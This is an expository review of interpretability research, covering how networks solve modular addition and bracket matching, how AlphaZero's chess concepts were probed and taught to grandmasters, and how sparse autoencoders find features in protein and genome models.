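Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p and keeping only the remainder. A 12-hour clock works this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used p = 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

The trained network was a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention copies information between positions in the input, in proportions the network calculates from the contents of those positions. An ordinary hidden layer then processes each position separately. This network had one transformer layer, with 512 hidden neurons. Each number had its own input neuron, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes before 6.

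The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorized them and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found repeating waves throughout the weights. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, and represents it by cos wa and sin wa. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, using the identities

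cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

For each possible answer c, the last step calculates

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc,

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, so the network never has to divide by p.

With only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on others. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

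This explanation passed unusually strict tests. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

The network's code is distributed: it represents each number as a pattern over several waves, and each neuron helps to represent many numbers. Someone who listed the numbers that activate one neuron would probably call it polysemantic. For example, the neighbours of 0 on the circle with k = 42 are 35 and 78, so a neuron tuned to that circle that responds strongly to 0 also responds strongly to them. The list looks arbitrary until the analyst knows how the circle is arranged. Thrun's box-shaped rules for the robot arm had a similar problem.

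### The same sum without attention

A transformer isn't necessary for this method. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a plain network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their totals, and wrote down a formula for weights that solve the task. Each neuron's input weights follow one cosine wave for the first number and another of the same frequency for the second. Squaring the sum of two cosines gives, among other terms,

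2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term in A + B contains the sum of the two numbers, and the other terms are noise. If the wave in each neuron's output weights has a phase equal to the sum of its two input phases, the useful terms add up across the neurons, while the unwanted terms keep random phases and largely cancel. Gromov found that ordinary training produces weights close to those given by this formula.

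A wider network of this kind has more copies of the same waves, with different phases, so the noise cancels better, but it has no more features to explain. This counts against the view that size by itself causes opacity, because the same formula describes a network of 500 neurons and one of 5,000. Søgaard could correctly reply that nobody can follow all 5,000 contributions to one answer, but an expert can still explain why their total is highest for the right number.

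The shape of the waves depends on the network's design. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that networks with ReLU neurons learn input weights that jump between two levels, forming square waves instead of smooth ones. The square shape seems to be an adaptation to the ReLU. In hand-built networks with 256 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 98.5 per cent accuracy and cosine waves gave 97.9 per cent. With squaring neurons, cosine waves did better, by a wide margin in narrow networks (95.6 against 80.2 per cent with 64 neurons).

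Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. The networks got only 0.40 per cent of unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing. When he replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves that matched their main frequency and phase, accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent. So the failed networks contained most of a correct method, although their answers did not show it.

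### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always learn the "clock" method, their name for the one Nanda and colleagues described. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. The second network can't use attention to multiply cosines, and it appeared to use a different method, which they call the "pizza".

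The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their midpoint is close to the centre, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock, which is the right answer. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint belongs to. The score for an answer c is

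|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The clock's score lacks the first factor, which falls to zero when a and b are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre and gives no direction. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the pizza network, it answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

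They then varied the attention strength. Networks with weak attention mostly used pizzas, and networks with strong attention mostly used clocks. The boundary was fairly sharp and also depended on the network's width. All of these networks had perfect accuracy, so testing their answers would not have revealed the switch.

### One algorithm or several

Two later papers argue that the contrast is much smaller than it looks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), the starting point is the total inside a first-layer neuron before the ReLU, which is approximately

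cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If the two phases are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every neuron tuned to that circle then depends on the same two sums, whatever its phase. These sums are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. If the phases are independent, the neurons depend on both angles separately, and the possible states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc of midpoints is a flattened projection of that torus.

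Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation among neurons of the same frequency, as expected for a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. The exception, a plain network that received the two numbers' codes side by side instead of added together, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally.

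This is good evidence that the first layers work alike, but the networks still differ in ways that matter for explaining them. With only one circle left, the pizza network, unlike the clock network, failed completely on certain differences between a and b. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description general enough to cover all of them. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and the frequencies combined leave one answer.

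The number of frequencies needed grows very slowly with p. According to their theorem, seven random frequencies are enough for p = 113 to give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a quarter of the maximum score. Ten are enough for a p ten times as large.

### What depth does to modular addition

McCracken and colleagues directly tested the effect of depth by training networks with one to four layers. A plain network with one hidden layer and a separate input neuron for each number learns every possible frequency (29 when p = 59). Adding a second hidden layer greatly reduces the number of frequencies, as does adding a trainable code for each number without an extra hidden layer. The researchers don't know why. In this case, depth left fewer things to explain, which is the opposite of what we would expect if opacity followed from depth.

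Individual neurons, however, differed between plain networks and transformers. In plain networks of up to four layers, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron with a sum of simple waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy, but in transformers this worked only for the first layer. Neurons in later layers combined waves in a, waves in b and waves in a + b, so describing each one correctly takes more terms.

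Zhong and colleagues have the strongest evidence on the other side. By a strict test, 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 10, 12 and 6 per cent of those with two, three and four layers. The remaining networks placed the numbers along lines or twisted curves, which the paper left for later analysis. The later theory assumes that each neuron follows waves, so it may not cover these networks. Deeper networks were therefore less likely to use the method researchers already understood, but this doesn't show that their methods are impossible to understand.

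The task doesn't determine the method in ordinary language models either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked about hours or months, it first does base-10 addition and then converts the total to the right cycle.

### Spreading one algorithm over more neurons

If the same algorithm can occupy few neurons or many, researchers can test whether the spread makes it harder to explain. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, did this for p = 31 in a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They measured the strength aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated the effective number of neurons as

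(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ².

A layer's effective count is 100 if 100 neurons have equal strength and the rest have none. With ordinary training, the first hidden layer had an effective count of about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused.

The unused neurons result from the training method. Back-propagation gives some neurons weaker corrections than others, and weight decay then outweighs the weaker ones. Sager and colleagues rescaled the corrections to be the same size for every neuron in the layer, without changing their direction. This raised the effective count to about 254, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

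Both networks used the same wave-based algorithm, and in both cases a trigonometric function fitted to the outputs classified every unseen pair correctly. So spreading the computation across 100 more neurons did not make it harder to explain, at least for people who already knew the algorithm. The extra neurons made the network more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The more concentrated network adapted about twice as fast to subtraction, largely by using its spare neurons.

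"Distributed" can mean that many neurons share the work, or that each neuron represents several unrelated features, which is called superposition. Sager and colleagues changed only how many neurons share the work, so their results don't show that superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in toy networks, is harmless.

### Balanced brackets

Neural networks can solve a task in a great many ways, even when it has a familiar textbook solution. In the bracket task, a network reads a string such as "[()" and predicts which brackets may come next. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Programmers solve this with a stack, a list where they add each open bracket to the end and remove it when it is closed. Earlier researchers had seen networks attend to the last unmatched open bracket, a pattern that looked like a stack.

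Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show that such patterns are optional. They study two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Their theorem concerns a requirement on the second layer's attention scores. For any open bracket and its matching closing bracket, the difference between the scores that the current closing bracket gives them must be the same whichever closing bracket is current. Under mild conditions, every network that predicts perfectly at all lengths meets this requirement, and any attention pattern that meets it can be part of a perfect solution.

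The proof inserts more and more matched pairs, such as "()", into a string. A matched pair should not affect what comes later, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel exactly. Otherwise, a thousand copies would outweigh everything else in the string, and the network could no longer identify which bracket was still open.

Completely even attention meets this condition too. Suppose the network gives every bracket in "[()" equal weight. The contributions of "(" and ")" cancel, leaving only that of "[", and the hidden layers that follow can compute that "]" is a valid next bracket. An analyst who looked only at the attention would see a flat pattern with no sign of the brackets. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with fixed, even attention were more than 99 per cent accurate.

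Ordinary training doesn't favour the stack either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks from 40 random starts, all at least 97 per cent accurate, and measured how much their attention patterns differed on one string. The difference averaged 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to pass on only the type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24. So the second layer's attention pattern revealed less when the first layer had more freedom to vary.

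Another of their theorems extends the warning to weights. For any one weight table in a large transformer with random weights, it is almost always possible to set some of the network's weights to zero in two different ways, so that the two resulting networks share that exact table but imitate two different smaller transformers. No single table is therefore enough to show what the whole network does.

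Depth plays a part here because an early stage can leave work undone only if a later stage can do it, but two layers are enough. The theorems limit only methods that inspect one component at a time, whereas Nanda and colleagues examined the input codes, attention, neurons and outputs together and confirmed their account by changing the network. Wen and colleagues accept that such work is compatible with theirs. An analyst can also measure how closely a network meets their balance condition. Networks that came closer to meeting it did better on strings about 16 times as long as those in training, and adding a penalty for violating a related condition improved accuracy.

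### A skull that people bred and a skull from training

Networks that do the bracket task equally well differ in their attention. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull but differ in their whole internal organization. One comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the variants they liked. The other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture.

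Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. Running it on every pixel shows everything the network can do. Plotting a hidden neuron's values over all the pixels gives an image of everything that neuron does, so a reader can see how the skull takes shape from neuron to neuron. Few other networks can be inspected this completely.

In the bred network, parts of the picture that belong together tend to come from shared neurons. For example, one neuron computes a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate, so it has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre. Later neurons can use it to make both sides of the skull at once. Kumar and colleagues call the ideal version of this a unified factored representation, in which the network computes each concept once and keeps it separate from the others.

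The trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate groups of neurons handle pieces of what should be one concept, and entangled because changing one thing alters unrelated parts of the picture. The paper compares this to software full of copied code. When individual weights were varied, the bred network was much better at changing one aspect of the picture while preserving the rest.

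The result is evidence that depth alone doesn't make a network opaque. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the bred network as an ordinary layered one that computes the same thing, and it was still orderly. The result also supports the view that how a network reaches its solution affects its internal organization. People on Picbreeder weren't aiming for a skull, and each network grew from simpler ones that already had useful regularities such as symmetry.

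The comparison does not show which part of that history is responsible. The breeding process chose the connections, the mix of curves and the weights, and visitors kept pictures that appealed to them. Clearly symmetrical pictures may be both more appealing and easier to build from orderly parts. The evidence comes from very few pictures, in networks that each draw only one, and Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain. They don't think gradient descent must produce disorder, and they suspect that evolution would also produce it if it were directed at a single fixed target. They suggest that large models have the same flaw, but this is a hypothesis.

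### Training language models to be readable

If a network's legibility depends on how it forms, designers could try to make networks legible. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on computer code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which a person could trace one by one.

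To find the circuit for a simple task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could without losing the ability to do the task. On average across the tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task was to close a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In that circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

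These models still have many layers, so depth doesn't prevent people from reading such circuits. The number of connections seems to matter more. But at a given size, removing more weights makes a model less capable. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights can be both more capable and easier to read. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, so it is still unclear how size affects readability at the scale of commercial models.

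Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, found a design that may not impose such a cost. It builds on mixture-of-experts models, but shrinks each block of neurons to a single neuron and removes its curve, so the neuron only multiplies and adds. A gating network scores a large pool of these neurons and picks eight in each of several parallel channels. The output of one channel is

Σ gᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · z),

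where z is the input, vᵢ and uᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i, and gᵢ is its score. Once the gate has chosen, the calculation contains no thresholds or curves, and anyone can write it as a single small table of weights.

Surprisingly, Schug's 1.2-billion-parameter model predicted text better without a ReLU in each neuron. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, was 18.2, and adding the ReLUs raised it to 21.1 (lower is better). The design without ReLUs was also competitive with standard designs trained with equal compute, at four different amounts of compute and in models of up to four billion parameters.

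The evidence for legibility comes from a much smaller model with four layers, trained on simple children's stories. Schug recorded which neurons the gate selected for each word and looked for words with similar selections. The selections for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and those for the name "Max" resembled those for other names. For "wore", even the closest matches had very different selections and no obvious connection in meaning.

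Similar use is weaker evidence than a traceable circuit, because it shows when the model uses a group of neurons but not what they contribute. A reader can write down exactly what the chosen neurons do to the input, but explaining the output also requires knowing why the gate chose them, and that choice depends on everything the earlier layers computed.

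## Chess, protein and genome networks: features for which people may have no words

People chose the categories that an image classifier has to learn, so it isn't very surprising that many of its neurons match human words. Networks that play chess or process proteins and DNA are less likely to develop such neurons. Because they handle no human language, researchers can use them to test whether opacity depends on language. But even after isolating a feature in one of these networks, a researcher may still not know what it means.

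### AlphaZero's network

DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without learning from human games. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result, and a search algorithm uses these numbers to explore possible continuations.

The network is convolutional, like InceptionV1, and not a transformer. Its input is a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids, most of which show where the pieces stand in the current position and the seven before it. Twenty blocks then process the input in turn. Each block contains two convolutional layers and a residual connection, a feature InceptionV1 lacks. Each block has 256 neurons that apply the same weights at every square, so it outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 values.

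In this design, depth lets information travel across the board. Each filter covers a three-by-three block of squares, so information spreads only one square per layer. A bishop in one corner can't affect the neurons at the opposite corner until the seventh layer.

### Probing for known concepts

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether a network trained without any human games would represent human chess concepts. They trained simple, separate models to predict known concepts from the network's hidden values, a method called probing.

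The researcher first needs a program that calculates the concept for any position, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. McGrath and colleagues ran AlphaZero on up to 100,000 positions from human games, recorded the values z in one block, and fitted

ĉ = w · z + b

to bring ĉ as close as possible to the concept's true value c. A penalty kept most of the 16,384 entries of w at zero. They then scored the probe on new positions with

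r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always outputs the average, c̄. For yes-or-no concepts they used a similar probe that outputs a probability.

The probe has to be simple. Every chess concept is a function of the board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate it from scratch, and its success would tell us nothing about AlphaZero. A linear probe can succeed only if the network has already done most of the calculation. As a check, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

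Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation rules people wrote by hand. McGrath and colleagues programmed another 116, such as forks and pins. They repeated the test for every block and for many saved copies of the network, which showed where and when each concept appeared.

Stockfish's overall score was almost impossible to predict early in training. Accuracy began to climb after 16,000 of the million training steps and levelled off at about 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten blocks. Many other concepts began to emerge around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. A second training run followed nearly the same course. McGrath and colleagues then used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of positions. The value of the pieces mattered most early in training, and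 king safety and mobility became important only later.

The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose throughout the network. The network therefore looks at least one move ahead without the search.

A deep network with more than 20 million weights represents many human concepts in a form that a weighted sum can extract, although nobody showed it how humans play. This is good evidence that human-like concepts don't depend on human data, but weaker evidence that people can explain the network, because probing has serious limits.

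The main drawback of probes is that they can find only concepts that someone has already named and programmed. Network Dissection's fixed list of labels has the same drawback.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The probe may have detected something that usually occurs with it. Researchers would normally check this by changing only the concept, but that is hard in chess. If a queen shields its king from attack, for example, moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check.

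A failed probe also doesn't show that the concept is absent. McGrath and colleagues had the most trouble probing for concepts about pawns. There are more pawns than any other kind of piece, so the relevant information may be spread over many neurons, and the penalty on w makes it harder for a probe to use them all. Accuracy for threats and the balance of pieces peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. Later blocks may have used this information and discarded it, or encoded it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover.

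McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules can leave out a pending capture because its search will play the capture out, while AlphaZero's network has to take it into account.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent. The researchers describe the deeper representations as "alien". McGrath and colleagues suggest less dramatic explanations. For example, the network may no longer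 need a separate record of who controls the centre when it is close to choosing a move. Probing can't show which explanation is right, because the named concept becomes harder to read either way. The decline appears in both a convolutional network and a transformer, so the type of network probably isn't the cause.

### Concepts that nobody had named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts without starting from human labels. They began with AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play for each position and several worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's values after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its values after t moves of a worse one. They looked for a direction v that separates the two lines:

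minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimizing it leaves most of them at zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because otherwise an all-zero v would satisfy it. When the inequality holds, the preferred line contains more of whatever v measures. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

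Many of these directions stand for familiar ideas or fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the other.

Next they tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected more positions in which the same v separated the preferred line from a worse one. They used an early version of AlphaZero as the student, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions, tested it on the others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the remaining concepts, 50 passes over a small set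 of examples brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the directions each set of games used. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions consistently reconstructed v better than the human ones did, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than two in a hundred concepts passed both filters.

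The novelty score compares games and doesn't measure what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely reach a position where it applies.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

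| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but that standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes that fit these results have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement.

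The cause of the improvement is less clear. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on other difficult positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's moves may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange ones, although players at this level do that anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

Two puzzles for one concept show why it is hard to name. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king position, which later allowed White to give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would have been losing. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice next to its own king.

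A strong player can explain each of these plans in ordinary chess terms, but explaining why they belong together is much harder. Schut and colleagues concede that the common element may not be obvious. They suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, though this description may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

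There may be a simple description of v that nobody has found yet. In the modular addition networks, the numbers that activated a neuron looked arbitrary until researchers knew how the network had arranged them on a circle. Or v may mix several ideas, in which case no single name would fit. Either way, the grandmasters' scores measure only how often they find AlphaZero's move, and a player who finds it more often may be no better at explaining why the network chooses it.

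### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. ESM-2 is a transformer trained to fill in missing amino acids. Researchers call it a protein language model because its training resembles that of a language model, although its training data contains no human language.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied a small version with six layers of 320 neurons each and eight million parameters in total, about as many as InceptionV1. For each layer they trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the 320 neuron values as a list of 10,240 feature values, most of them zero. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records the binding sites, structural regions and other properties of known proteins.

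Deciding what counts as a match was not straightforward. One feature was active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It was never wrong, but it covered only 1.1 per cent of the labelled amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision P as the share of active positions that have the label, and recall R as the share of labelled regions where the feature is active at least once. They combined them as

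F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

and counted a match if F1 was above 0.5. The recombinase feature scores 1 by this method. It would score about 0.02 if recall counted single amino acids.

At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, compared with up to 2,548 features. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review from October 2026, puts the number of features at 2,309. The neurons covered 15 concepts and the features 143. Simon and Zou consider this strong evidence of superposition.

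The first comparison exaggerates the difference, because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. Matches were found for 14 per cent of neurons and 25 per cent of features. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence that the features separate things that the neurons mix. Simon and Zou also repeated the procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of that copy's features matched single amino acids, but none matched a binding site or any other biological concept they tested for. So the matches reflect what ESM-2 learned in training and not just the protein sequences or the autoencoder.

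Simon and Zou showed that ESM-2 uses one group of features. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this pattern. When the researchers increased one of these features at a single glycine, ESM-2 assigned a higher probability to glycine at a hidden position three places further along. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were increased.

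*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a protein transformer with six billion parameters, hundreds of times larger than the model Simon and Zou used. Its autoencoder turns 2,560 values in layer 60 into 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active for each amino acid. Anyone can download the feature values for 6.8 billion proteins. The method therefore works on a much larger model, but a person still has to find out what the features mean.

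### Genomes

Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). It processes one letter at a time and is mostly not a transformer. Its design is called StripedHyena (*Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints*). In the first Evo model, which has the same type of design, convolutions over long stretches of DNA do most of the processing, supplemented by a few attention layers (*Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*). Most genome models that handle very long sequences are not transformers, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence's length (*Transformer models in genomics*).

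Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of Evo 2. Some of the autoencoder's features correspond to boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others to elements of protein structure. The same tool finds recognizable features in a transformer and in Evo 2, which is built mainly from convolutions. This is further evidence that opacity doesn't come from one type of network.

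Mukherjee explains, however, that the researchers found these features by working "concept-first", starting with a known biological concept and searching for a feature that matched it. Researchers usually start with a feature and try to work out what it means. A concept-first search is efficient, but like probing, it can't discover a concept that biologists don't already have, and it doesn't show what proportion of the features are readable.

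A match can also be less exact than its label implies. One Evo 2 feature responds to prophages, which are viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. In some it was active only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the feature averaged 0.636, while a classifier that used Evo 2's hidden values scored 0.680. That's impressive for a single feature that developed without labels, but someone who relied on the name "prophage feature" would often be wrong about when it is active.

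*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of Evo 2, found that the autoencoders' features were more interpretable than the model's raw values in 42 of 55 tests with known genomic concepts. Features from intermediate layers did especially well.

Some of what Evo 2 has learned doesn't fit the idea of separate features. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* reports that the model represents how closely species are related as distances along a curved surface. A sparse autoencoder would split this surface into pieces, as it would the circle of weekdays in language models. Biologists have had a name for this structure since the nineteenth century, but finding it in the model still took a separate geometric analysis.

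### Checking a feature that has no name

Across ESM-2's layers, fewer than 20 per cent of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest could be meaningless, or they could represent real properties that the database lacks. Databases do have gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main catalogue of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because establishing each one takes a lot of laboratory work.

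Simon and Zou found such gaps by looking at apparent mistakes. One feature, which marks a pattern called the Nudix box, was strongly active in a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, although every other protein with such high activity had one. A second database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein contains the pattern. Another feature pointed to possible binding sites in bacterial enzymes for which Swiss-Prot lists none. No other database could settle that case, and Simon and Zou say it needs further validation.

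In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams et al. (2025) treat such features as hypotheses. If a feature helps to predict a protein's properties but matches no known function, it may reflect a mechanism that biologists haven't discovered.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, from September 2026, does this for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features that were more active in heat-resistant nanobodies marked chemical bonds and amino acids that biologists already knew to be stabilizing. Others marked amino acids with no known role in stability. A laboratory can test each of these amino acids by replacing it and measuring whether the nanobody then unfolds at a lower temperature. According to the paper, interpreting a feature still depends heavily on experts examining it by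 hand.

A laboratory test like this doesn't require a name for the feature. It could show that the feature tracks something real about proteins, but showing that the model uses the feature requires a separate test on the model, as with the glycine features.

### Krenn's worry and Kim's lessons

Physicists already use neural networks to identify phases of matter and find gravitational lenses, as Mario Krenn describes in *Physics Insights from Neural Networks*. Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, now expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps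 also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

When Quanta Magazine (2019) profiled Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, she wanted to build AI that could explain itself to anyone. She now tries to teach people at least part of what a network has learned. She borrows an idea from education, the zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. World champions were a sensible choice of students because they were more likely than anyone else to grasp AlphaZero's ideas.

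The chess results give some support to Kim's optimism. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies in a given position. People learn general rules, such as not giving up a queen for lesser pieces, and these rules stop them from considering some good moves. If they're right, many of AlphaZero's "new" concepts are unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones, and people can learn them from examples even if nobody has named them.

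But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filters, including a test of whether another network could learn them from a few examples. The grandmasters' improvement therefore doesn't show that people could learn the concepts that were filtered out. Many of those concepts were probably noise or already familiar, so their exclusion doesn't support Krenn's fear either.

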